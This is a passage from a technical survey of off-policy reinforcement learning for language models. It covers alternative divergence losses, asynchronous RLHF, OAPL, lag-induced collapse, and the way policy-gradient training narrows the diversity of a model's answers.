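Fawkes and Hartford change the loss but keep the source and the target fixed. They show that many functions of the residual, including the square, are minimised at the tilted distribution, whether the responses are old or new. On new responses, each function's gradient matches that of a different divergence between the policy and the target. A parameter α indexes the best-known divergences. The squared loss corresponds to α = 1, and α = 0 gives the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the target's responses instead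 of the policy's.

The functions differ in how strongly they react to errors of each sign. Differentiating them gives the force on a response that has a twentieth or twenty times its target probability:

| Loss | Upward push at one twentieth | Downward push at twenty times |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (α = 0) | 19 | 0.95 |
| Squared, or reverse KL (α = 1) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Pearson (α = 2) | 0.95 | 19 |

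The forward KL loss penalises the policy most heavily for giving responses too little probability, so it tends to spread the policy out. The Pearson loss penalises excess probability most heavily and does little to recover missing responses. On a synthetic grid with four high-reward corners, a policy trained with the forward KL loss found all four sooner than one trained with ordinary trajectory balance, while a policy trained with the Pearson loss stayed in the first corner it found.

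In their language-model experiments, Fawkes and Hartford trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on two sets of maths problems, with a lag of 50 updates. Each configuration ran for 300 steps with three random seeds. The losses used no clipping or importance weights. As before, losses that cover more of the target produced policies with higher entropy but somewhat lower reward. Standard GRPO did not work at this lag, and an optimised version of PPO gave inconsistent results across models.

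The trade-off exists even though all the losses have the same minimum, because training stops before reaching it. It is milder for language models than the table suggests. A small β makes the residuals very large (at β = 0.005, a reward of 1 multiplies a probability by $e^{200}$), so Fawkes and Hartford multiply them by β before applying the loss. With rewards between 0 and 1, a typical residual at the start of training is then at most 1 in size. At a residual of size 1, the forward KL loss pushes a neglected response upward only 2.7 times as hard as the Pearson loss, compared with 20 times in the table.

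## Sample efficiency: what off-policy training saves

Off-policy training can save labels, generated responses, updates or hours. Mu-GRPO, for example, saved Tian and colleagues only hours.

The most important saving depends on where the reward comes from. If people judge the responses, labels are the main expense, and a fixed set of pairs needs labelling only once. Fresh pairs need new judgements throughout training, which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes can greatly increase computing and annotation costs. If a program checks the answers, labels cost almost nothing, and generating the responses is the main expense.

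### Reuse, parallel generation and replay buffers

Reuse means training on the same response more than once. If each response is used in three updates instead of one, the same number of updates needs a third as many responses and labels. However, the model changes between uses, so later updates train it on responses from an older version of itself, and it may overfit to them.

Generating and training in parallel saves time, but it doesn't reduce the number of responses or updates. Suppose one set of chips takes 60 seconds to generate a batch and another takes 40 seconds to train on it. Each batch takes 100 seconds if they take turns, and 60 if they work at the same time with the trainer one batch behind. This overlap can at most double the speed, and only if both jobs take equally long. The gain is smaller if the original system already switched all its chips between the two jobs, because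 fewer chips were idle.

Long responses cause a further delay, since a whole batch may have to wait for the slowest one to finish. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes two systems that avoid this wait. APRIL sets unfinished responses aside and resumes them in a later round. AReaL separates generation from training completely, so one response can contain segments generated by several versions of the policy.

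A replay buffer is a store of past responses and their rewards, from which the trainer draws its batches. It allows reuse and parallel generation, and lets the developer choose which old responses to learn from. RePO, for instance, selects them by recency and reward. ARPO mixes stored responses with fresh ones to reduce the number of GRPO groups with no learning signal. If all 8 answers in a group are wrong, replacing one with a stored correct answer would give that answer an advantage of about +2.65, without the developer having to generate a new response.

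Such a batch mixes responses from several versions of the policy and favours some responses over others, so it no longer follows the distribution of any single policy. The squared-error losses of the previous section can use it without the importance weights that a policy gradient would need.

### Asynchronous RLHF

Before building a parallel system, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (*Asynchronous RLHF*, 2024) measured how much lag different losses can tolerate. They trained a 410-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In each round, the model generated N batches and then made one update on each, so the last batch was N − 1 updates old when the model trained on it. This is semi-online training, which Lanchantin and colleagues later studied with DPO. Every run used about 130,000 responses, so any drop in quality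 at high N is a drop in sample efficiency.

PPO's win rate against human-written summaries fell steadily as N rose from 1 to 64, although N = 1 and N = 2 gave similar results. Lag seemed to slow PPO's progress without changing the trade-off between win rate and divergence from the starting model, since the runs at every N followed the same general curve.

PPO was the best method at N = 1, but online DPO tolerated lag best and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at N = 64. RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that estimates its baseline from several samples, deteriorated much as PPO did. Online DPO also used two responses per prompt where the others used one. To test whether the second response explained its robustness, Noukhovitch and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the better of two responses, but this method also deteriorated with lag. They suggest that the contrast between the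 two responses helps. It may also help that the DPO loss, unlike PPO's, remains valid for old responses.

Lag harmed larger policies less. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters came close to the best result even at N = 64. A larger reward model did not reduce the harm from lag.

They then used online DPO and ran generation and training in parallel, with a lag of one update. On a chat task with an 8-billion-parameter model, the parallel run took 142 minutes and the synchronous one 230, and GPT-4o preferred each model's answers to human-written ones 57.2% of the time. On GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter model, the parallel run reached 52.6% accuracy in 129 minutes and the synchronous one 52.2% in 218. The paper reports speed-ups of 38% and 68%, but the first is a reduction in time and the second an increase in speed. By the same measure, the parallel runs were 1.62 and 1.69 times as fast, so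 there is little sign that running in parallel speeds up maths more than chat.

The synchronous chat run kept one GPU for generation and seven for training, so some GPUs were always idle. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous software would probably beat their synchronous setup, so a stronger baseline might have reduced the speed-up.

Two further experiments on summarisation changed how responses were used in training. The first made up to three updates on each batch, and the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters reached higher win rates from the same number of responses. The second generated four responses per prompt instead of two, trained only on the best and worst, and halved the number of updates. This reached the same win rate in just over half the time, but the total number of responses was unchanged because each update used twice as many.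 In both experiments, the policy ended further from its starting model for a given win rate.

### Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony

Bartoldson and colleagues combined parallel generation and a replay buffer with the trajectory balance loss. Their system has several searchers and one trainer, each on its own GPU. The searchers hold copies of the policy and constantly generate and score responses. Every $k$ updates, they add their responses to a shared buffer and receive the trainer's latest weights.

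For each prompt, the trainer uses responses from the latest exchange with probability $m$. Otherwise it samples from the whole buffer, either favouring high rewards or sampling evenly across high and low ones. Responses from the latest exchange are at most $2k-1$ updates old, while the others can be almost as old as the run. Sampling only high-reward responses could make the policy less diverse, which is one reason for mixing the two buffer-sampling rules.

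On GSM8K, the system raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.3% to 54.6%, averaged over three runs, in 82 minutes on four GPUs. It scored two percentage points higher than the parallel online DPO of Noukhovitch and colleagues and trained 1.6 times as fast on the same number of GPUs. Only VinePPO, an on-policy variant of PPO, had comparable accuracy, and the system trained nearly 50 times as fast. That speed-up is based on an estimated training time of about 69 hours for VinePPO (650 steps at 380 seconds each).

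The GSM8K runs used $m=0.95$ and $k=2$, so about 95% of the draws were at most three updates old. Data this recent is as fresh as the data in most GRPO runs described as "on-policy". Lower values of $m$ and less frequent exchanges both reduced accuracy. The result is therefore much stronger evidence for parallel generation than for learning from old responses.

The system could use older data for summarisation, with $m=0.5$ and $k=10$. At 410 million parameters, it matched PPO's win rate of 0.86, compared with 0.85 for online DPO, with about the same divergence from the starting model. It was about five times as fast as parallel online DPO at that size and 3.8 times as fast at 2.8 billion parameters. Too much old data still reduced the win rate, which was 0.80 at $m=0.6$ and 0.82 at $m=0.5$ but fell to 0.67 at $m=0.4$. In the published version, Bartoldson and colleagues extend the experiments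 to models of up to 7 billion parameters and report high accuracy even as asynchrony grows.

Training on fewer responses may explain part of the fivefold speed-up. Running generation and training in parallel can't explain it, because the DPO baseline did that too. The summarisation runs trained on 41,000 or 68,000 responses, compared with about 130,000 in the standard runs of Noukhovitch and colleagues, and the GSM8K runs trained on 98,000 compared with 512,000. These figures count the responses in the trainer's batches, not those the searchers generated. Three of the four GPUs were generating responses the whole time, and the summarisation runs began with 10,000 responses already in the buffer, so any saving in generation is less clear than the saving in training.

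The two methods also differ in their loss and in the number of responses per prompt, which was 20 for trajectory balance and 2 or 4 for online DPO. More responses per prompt make the estimate of $\log Z$ less noisy. On the other hand, Bartoldson and colleagues ran summarisation at higher numerical precision than the baseline and without its acceleration software, so their speed-up could have been larger.

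### OAPL

The clearest claim to need fewer generated responses comes from Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*. Their method is called Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy, or OAPL. It starts from KL-penalised reward maximisation but measures the divergence from the sampler, μ, which is the copy of the policy that generated the responses. The optimum is again a tilted distribution,

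$$\pi^*(y)=\mu(y)\,e^{(r(y)-V^*)/\beta},\qquad V^*=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right].$$

Here $V^*$ is $\beta\log Z$, the best attainable value of the penalised objective. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)}=r(y)-V^*.$$

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage, or how much better a response is than the optimal value. $V^*$ is an average over the sampler's responses, so a group of $G$ of them is enough to estimate it:

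$$\hat V=\beta\log\left(\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r_i/\beta}\right).$$

OAPL then fits the left-hand side to the right by least squares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OAPL}}=\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\mu(y_i)}-(r_i-\hat V)\right)^2.$$

Apart from a factor of β², OAPL's loss is the trajectory balance loss with the sampler as the reference model and a different estimate of $Z$. Unlike the batch estimate in the previous section, OAPL's estimate approaches the true $Z$ as the group grows, even at the start of training, because the responses come from the reference distribution.

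For a group of 8 responses with 2 correct and β = 1, the estimated value is $\log\left((2e+6)/8\right)$, or about 0.357, so each correct response has an advantage of about +0.643 and each wrong one has about −0.357. The targets for the probability ratio are $e^{0.643}\approx1.90$ and $e^{-0.357}\approx0.70$. If the sampler's true success rate is 25%, the target success rate is 0.25 × 1.90, or about 48%.

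$\hat V$ approaches the average reward, 0.25 here, as β grows, and the highest reward in the group as β shrinks. If the 8 responses are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the loss only pulls the policy back towards the sampler.

The full algorithm has a short loop:

1. Copy the policy's weights to the sampler and empty the buffer.
2. Let the sampler generate groups of responses and add them to the buffer, while the trainer minimises the loss on responses drawn from it.
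3. After $L$ updates, go back to step 1.

Emptying the buffer ensures that each value estimate uses responses from one sampler, but it also means the target moves at every refresh. If training reached its target each time, the success rate in the example would rise from 25% to 48% and then to 71%, and after $n$ rounds the policy would be proportional to $\mu_0\,e^{nr/\beta}$, where $\mu_0$ is the first sampler. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but does not keep it near the original model, and Ritter and colleagues add no separate penalty for that.

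The experiments set β to 1 in the estimate of $\hat V$ and to 0.001 in front of the log-ratio. With 0.001 in both places, the advantages in the example would be about +0.001 and −0.999, and nearly all of the training signal would come from making wrong answers less likely. Using 1 for the value estimate brings the two advantages closer in size, but the tilted distribution then no longer minimises the loss. The loss's target is for each correct response to become $e^{643}$ times as likely, which can't happen for all of them because together they already have a quarter of the probability.

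In practice, then, the useful thing about the loss is the update it produces. A gradient descent step changes a response's log-probability in proportion to

$$r_i-\hat V-0.001\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\mu(y_i)}.$$

This is close to REINFORCE with $\hat V$ as the baseline and a weak pull towards the sampler. Old responses do not destabilise training as easily as they do with importance weights, because the last term stays small. It is only 0.01 for the earlier 1,000-token response, whose importance weight was about 21,000. The pull also grows as a wrong response becomes less likely. In the example, the push on a wrong response shrinks from −0.357 to −0.257 after its log-probability falls by 100 nats. This should help limit the runaway suppression of wrong answers that made GRPO collapse at high lag.

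### OAPL on mathematics

Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking on competition problems, with a refresh every 50 updates. They compared it with GRPO, which had a lag of at most one update and an extra importance weight for differences between the training and generation software. OAPL was more accurate than GRPO on 2025 problems from AIME, HMMT and BRUMO, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts. Each score is the average of the best accuracies from three runs. OAPL's accuracy also rose more steadily, and training remained stable with a refresh every 100 updates.

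The policy's entropy collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL. Ritter and colleagues attribute this to the infrequent refreshes and the pull towards the sampler. They also measured pass@k, for k up to 256, using each method's checkpoint with the best single-attempt accuracy. OAPL did better than GRPO on average and on every competition except BRUMO, where both exceeded 90% by k = 64. Both methods improved on the starting model at every k, contrary to earlier claims that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find.

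This experiment does not show a saving in responses, because both methods used groups of 8 and the same batch size. It also does not separate the effect of lag from the effect of the loss. OAPL with a refresh after every update could be even better, and GRPO without clipping might keep more of its entropy. The reported OAPL result is the best of four combinations of its two β values, though neither method had its optimiser settings tuned.

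### OAPL on code

The saving in responses comes from a second experiment, where Ritter and colleagues tried to match DeepCoder, the GRPO-trained coding model that was also a baseline for GFlowRL. They started from the same 14-billion-parameter model as DeepCoder and generated 8 responses to each of DeepCoder's training prompts. They dropped the prompts with no correct response, then trained for one pass of 418 updates without a refresh. They used the resulting model to generate 8 responses to each of 4,000 prompts and trained it on these for four more passes.

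Training the OAPL model took about 200,000 responses, while DeepCoder used about 650,000. On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, the OAPL model matched or slightly outperformed DeepCoder at every k that Ritter and colleagues tested. DeepCoder limited its responses to 16,000 tokens for the first 160 of its 650 steps, so counting every response equally overstates the compute it used. When they counted each of these shorter responses as half a response, DeepCoder's total fell to about 580,000, still 2.9 times as many as the OAPL model used.

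The second round needed only 32,000 new responses because it used each one up to four times.

DeepCoder is an existing model with a different training recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning off-policy. Dropping unsolved prompts before training may account for some of the saving, since these prompts give GRPO no signal either. Ritter and colleagues also reported the best score among the four checkpoints from the second round. They could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, so they compared OAPL with the lower score they measured. The experiment does show that two rounds of generation are enough to train a good coding model. Measuring how much of the threefold saving is due to OAPL would require a GRPO run with the same prompts and number of responses.

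### The price of lag

Lag can also make training less efficient. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, varying the number of updates between refreshes of the sampler, $s$, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The largest learning rate that kept training stable was roughly proportional to $1/s$. This is plausible because the gap between the policy and its sampler is the sum of the updates since the last refresh, so it depends on their number and size.

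This relationship limits what a longer lag can save. Suppose progress depends roughly on the number of updates times the learning rate. At the edge of stability, raising $s$ from 4 to 16 requires cutting the learning rate to a quarter, so the same progress takes four times as many updates. If each update uses a new batch, it also takes four times as many responses, with the same number of refreshes. A longer lag saves time without requiring more responses only while the learning rate is below the stability limit.

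Lowering the learning rate may also just postpone the failure. Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. Experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model at $s=16$ fitted the same pattern. A long period of rising reward is therefore weak evidence that a run is stable.

Song and colleagues used plain GRPO. Methods such as OAPL and Mu-GRPO change the loss so that it tolerates more lag between the generators and the model being trained. Without such changes, developers tend to give the generators new weights often. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) reports stable training with on-policy losses when the generators received new weights every 1 to 4 updates.

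An old response can also carry less information than a fresh one. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that as lag grows, a few responses with large importance weights dominate each update. The paper tracks this with the effective sample size, usually defined as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$ for weights $w$. If one response in a batch of 8 has a weight of 20 and the others have 0.5, the effective sample size is about 1.4, so the developer generates 8 responses but learns from little more than one. The paper's method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and chooses the baseline that minimises the noise. Training remained stable at a lag of 128 updates.

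### When fresh pairs are worth more

With preference pairs, the number of labels can matter more than the number of responses. In an early comparison, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LIONs*, used DPO to train a 2-billion-parameter model on up to 100,000 existing pairs of responses from various other models. They also continued training the model trained on 10,000 of these pairs, using pairs of its own responses. The chat score is the share of comparisons a model won against GPT-3.5, as judged by GPT-4o, and the knowledge score is an average over reasoning, maths and knowledge tests.

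| Training pairs | Chat score | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 8.8 | 54.67 |
| 10,000 existing | 12.7 | 55.31 |
| 100,000 existing | 14.9 | 55.96 |
| 10,000 existing, then 1,000 of its own | 12.7 | 55.32 |
| 10,000 existing, then 5,000 of its own | 13.4 | 55.31 |
| 10,000 existing, then 10,000 of its own | 14.6 | 55.32 |

For a model already trained on 10,000 existing preference pairs, adding 10,000 of its own pairs improved the chat score nearly as much as adding 90,000 more existing ones. If the chat score grows with the logarithm of the number of existing pairs, training on a total of 20,000 existing pairs would give about 13.4, so the model's own pairs still seem to help considerably more than the same number of existing ones.

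The 10,000 new pairs also required 50,000 new responses, because the model wrote five for each prompt and Yu and colleagues kept only the best and the worst. A small ranking model judged these responses, whereas people and GPT-4 had labelled the existing pairs. Using the model's own responses therefore reduced the number of labels but increased the number of responses generated. The two kinds of pair also had different prompts and judges, which may explain some of the difference.

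Yu and colleagues call this training online, but all the new responses were generated in a single round, from the checkpoint at which the second stage began, so they became more out of date as training went on. The result suggests that responses from a recent copy of the model can be more useful than responses from other models, even if the model has since changed.

The knowledge score, however, rose with more existing pairs but not with more of the model's own. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model is unlikely to gain new knowledge from responses it wrote itself. One compromise is to generate a batch of the model's own responses before training and mix the resulting pairs with an existing dataset, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* does.

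## Diversity: what narrows a model's answers

A model can lose variety because its training target is narrow, because the updates drop good answers on the way to the target, or because the training responses are too alike. Changing only the source of the responses does not change the target, so any effect of off-policy training on variety must come from the updates or the data.

### What the target keeps

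In the running example, the tilted distribution keeps A, B and C at 50:9:1 at every β, so weakening the KL penalty does not raise C's probability relative to A's. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude from this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that KL-penalised training often has a narrow optimum, which perfect optimisation and unlimited computing would not change.

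The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper is too strong when rewards are equal. They call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward answer is likely, and the reference model in the example already fails that test. The tilted distribution inherits this narrowness but does not add to it.

With unequal rewards the target can collapse. For any two responses,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

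Suppose a reward model scores C at 1.1 and A and B at 1. At β = 0.1, C makes up about 4% of the correct answers. At β = 0.026 it is as likely as A, and at β = 0.01 it makes up 99.7%. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that at the common setting of β = 0.001, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than $10^{43}$. Learned scores are almost never equal, so when β is small, noise in the reward model can determine which good answer the trained model almost always gives.

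Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. It sets a threshold for a good answer and picks an anchor $z$, the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Each good answer then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

and the rest keep their original rewards. The added term cancels the reference model's bias. With β = 0.2 in the example, B's reward rises to 1.34 and C's to 1.78, and the target becomes a third each for A, B and C. At β = 0.001 the bonus for C would be only 0.004.

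MARA works on the responses in the current batch, so an answer that the model never writes gets no bonus. It also evens out probability across responses rather than across ideas. If one method of solving a problem has a thousand phrasings and another has ten, a uniform target over phrasings gives the first method 99% of the probability.

*SAGE* reshapes the reference distribution instead, using signals such as the model's uncertainty. The two approaches are interchangeable in the formula, since adding $\beta\log 50$ to C's reward has the same effect as multiplying its reference probability by 50.

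*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the usual KL penalty and proposes other f-divergences, which have the form $\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ for a convex function $f$. At the optimum, $r(y)-\beta f'(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ is the same for every response that the policy still produces, so if $f$ is strictly convex, two responses with equal rewards have equal ratios $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Therefore, no such penalty can move A, B and C away from 50 : 9 : 1. A different divergence can still help during training. The forward KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, grows without limit as the policy's probability of an answer that the reference model gives approaches zero. Estimating this penalty from the reference model's responses raises that probability again, even after the policy has stopped producing the answer.

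### How policy gradients widen gaps between equal answers

Without a penalty, the average reward is the same however a policy divides its probability among A, B and C. Policy-gradient updates nevertheless favour the answer that is already most common. Give each answer one free logit $z_i$, so that its probability $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$. The gradient of the average reward $J$ with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i(r_i-J)$, the answer's probability times its advantage. The log-ratio of two answers then changes at the rate

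$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i(r_i-J)-p_j(r_j-J),$$

where $t$ is the total step size so far. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this result and build their case on it. In the running example A and B both have an advantage of 0.40, so the log-ratio of A to B grows at (0.50 − 0.09)(1 − 0.60) = 0.164 per unit of step size. The two answers are equally good, but A turns up more often and so collects more of the updates.

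Sinha and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the most likely answer's lead grows exponentially. With equal rewards, the lead grows more slowly. Each correct answer's advantage equals the probability still on D, so the drift weakens as the model stops making mistakes, but considerable narrowing happens first. When the model is right 99% of the time, the same equations put A at 0.962, B at 0.026 and C at 0.002. The ratio of A to B has risen from 5.6 to 37, and B and C are both less likely than before training, although every sample of them earned the full reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds this up without changing the path the probabilities follow (at least in large groups), because it multiplies all of a prompt's advantages by the same number.

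The narrowing comes from the objective combined with ordinary gradient steps, so the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper, which attributes it to the objective, is only partly right. If each update added the advantage itself to the logit, as natural policy gradient does in this setting, A, B and C would rise together and keep their proportions. Real networks also share parameters between answers, so the equation is only a guide to their behaviour.

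A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards 50:9, but often too weakly to matter. When β = 0.001 and the policy is 99% accurate, the penalty shifts the advantages of A and B by less than 0.002, while the remaining errors give each an advantage of 0.01.

GX-Chen and colleagues observed this kind of drift in a language model when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The penalised target keeps the base model's proportions. Yet across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. In most runs this was 1, which the base model favours. The target can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because no value of β reverses the base model's preference. Chance in the early samples probably decided those runs. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

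Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, describe a similar decline during training with verifiable rewards. They call it irreversible and attribute it to reinforcing common correct answers while suppressing wrong ones. The irreversibility makes sense for on-policy training, which cannot reinforce an answer the model no longer writes. A stored dataset could still contain that answer, which is the best theoretical reason to expect off-policy data to help.

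### Inverse probability scaling

To correct this, Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by its current probability, so that common answers no longer receive larger updates. The logits then change at the rate $r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k$, which is zero when every answer's probability is proportional to its reward. In the running example, the initial rates are −0.50 for A, +0.73 for B, +0.97 for C and −1.20 for D, and the policy settles at a probability of one third for each correct answer.

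Their modified version of GRPO, IPS-GRPO, estimates the probabilities from the group. Suppose a group of eight contains A four times, B once and D three times. The estimated probabilities of A and B are 1/2 and 1/8, so their rewards become 2 and 8. The mean reward is 2, so A's advantage is zero, B's is strongly positive and D's is negative.

The next table compares the policies discussed so far. The last column gives the expected number of different correct answers in eight draws.

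| Policy | A | B | C | D | Different correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 0.2 | 0.830 | 0.149 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 1.85 |
| Plain policy gradient at 99% accuracy | 0.962 | 0.026 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 1.21 |
| Target of MARA or inverse scaling | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | about 0 | 2.88 |

Sinha and colleagues tested their method on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers, such as all the causal graphs that fit some observations. The score is the percentage of valid answers that appear among a model's samples.

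| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

FlowRL did well on its developers' diversity test but recovered fewer answers than GRPO on two of the three tasks. This fits the earlier finding that length normalisation makes FlowRL's target very sharp.

The gain from inverse scaling depends on tuning. The score of 43.9 on causal graphs came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and probability floor (a minimum that stops rare answers from getting very large rewards). With groups of four, the method scored 17.6, barely above GRPO.

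The method also needs a way to tell whether two responses have the same outcome. That is easy for graphs, but the correct responses to a maths problem usually share one final answer. Scaling by outcome would therefore not distinguish an algebraic solution from a geometric one. In a grid experiment with two equally good destinations, IPS-GRPO kept reaching both destinations but used only a few of the routes to each.

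### Pass@k at large k

Training with verifiable rewards usually raises accuracy on a single attempt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their starting models on maths, code and visual reasoning to test whether training also enlarges the set of problems that a model can solve with many attempts. The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead with 128 attempts.

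Two made-up problems show how both results can be true. Before training, a model solves an easy problem 60% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. Afterwards the rates are 95% and 0.1%. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 31% to 48%. But the chance of solving the hard problem at least once in 128 attempts falls from 92% to 12%, so average pass@128 falls from 96% to 56%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, since a maths answer can be right when the reasoning is wrong. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the responses to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Guessing is also very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests, and the results on code followed the same pattern.

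Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so less random sampling explains only part of the lost variety. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

The choice of algorithm made little difference when Yue and colleagues trained models with six methods, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO. The base model's pass@256 was between 42.6 and 43.9 points higher than the single-attempt accuracy of each trained model. All six are policy-gradient methods that learn from the model's own recent responses. The study did not include DPO or training at high lag, so it does not show that off-policy training would have avoided the loss.

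Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising, because the tilted distribution makes rare correct answers more likely. The way training code applies the penalty may explain the drop. Shah and colleagues examined four common ways of adding it and found that only one, subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, gives the correct gradient on fresh responses. Putting the same log-ratio in the loss gives an average gradient of zero, so a penalty added this way has no systematic effect. Training with correct gradients also produced better models.

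Later work disputes how general the loss at large k is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the finding for standard training and attributes it to the lack of a learning signal. When a problem calls for a new kind of reasoning, every sampled answer is wrong, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. The paper argues that an external curriculum can make the reward informative and so extend what a model can solve.

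Ritter and colleagues found that both OAPL and GRPO beat the starting model's pass@k at every k up to 256. Their starting model, training problems and benchmarks all differ from those of Yue and colleagues, so it is not clear which of these differences matters. But if GRPO sometimes avoids a fall in pass@k at large k, then neither reinforcement learning nor on-policy training always causes one.

Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on responses from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The trained model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k plotted. The training data was off-policy, though the loss was supervised, and it gave the model correct solutions that the model's own samples rarely or never contained.

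### Varied wording and varied solutions

One measure of diversity can rise while another falls on the same model. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward and scored the results in several ways. The wording column measures distinct word sequences, the meaning column gives the average distance between embeddings (numerical summaries of what a text is about), and the last column counts functionally different answers.

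| Model | Wording | Meaning | Different kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Every trained model's answers varied more in wording but less in meaning than the starting model's. MARA did best on variety of wording and on the number of different kinds of answer, but the standard errors on that number are about 0.25, so only MARA's forward-KL version is clearly ahead of GRPO or RLOO on that count. MARA did not restore the lost variety in meaning.

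Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety is of little use unless the answers are also good. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks and ran the programs that models produced. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors, and two valid programs as different if they gave different outputs on the same inputs, so differences such as variable names did not count.

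Models tuned on preferences, whether with DPO, PPO or GRPO, produced more distinct valid programs than base models or models with supervised fine-tuning alone. This was because many more of their programs were valid, even though the valid programs were less varied. The tilted distribution in the running example similarly yields 1.85 different correct answers in eight draws, compared with 1.60 for the reference model, with no more variety among the correct answers. Reinforcement learning in particular reduced variety in the wording and structure of the code, but not in what the programs did.

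The study used publicly released models with different training data, so it is better evidence about preference tuning in general than about any one algorithm. A drop in a diversity score based on wording or embeddings is weak evidence that a model can produce fewer good solutions.

### DPO narrows answers too

Early evidence for the loss of diversity came from on-policy training. According to Shypula and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to write summaries in 2023 and found that summaries from PPO varied less in both wording and meaning than those from supervised fine-tuning. The comparison did not include an offline preference method, so it could not show whether training on newly sampled responses caused the difference.

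DPO also narrows a model's answers. In Kwon and colleagues' dialogue experiment, supervised fine-tuning scored 54.6 for diversity of meaning and PPO scored 51.2, while the two offline methods, DPO and IPO, scored only 35.3 and 32.1.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared more methods on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it to summarise Reddit posts, then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 news articles. The offline methods included KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and uses no reference model. The win rate is the percentage of summaries that a GPT-5-nano judge preferred to the human-written ones.

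| Method | Training responses | Diversity of meaning | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Stored | 0.46 | 36.1 |
| KTO | Stored | 0.41 | 51.1 |
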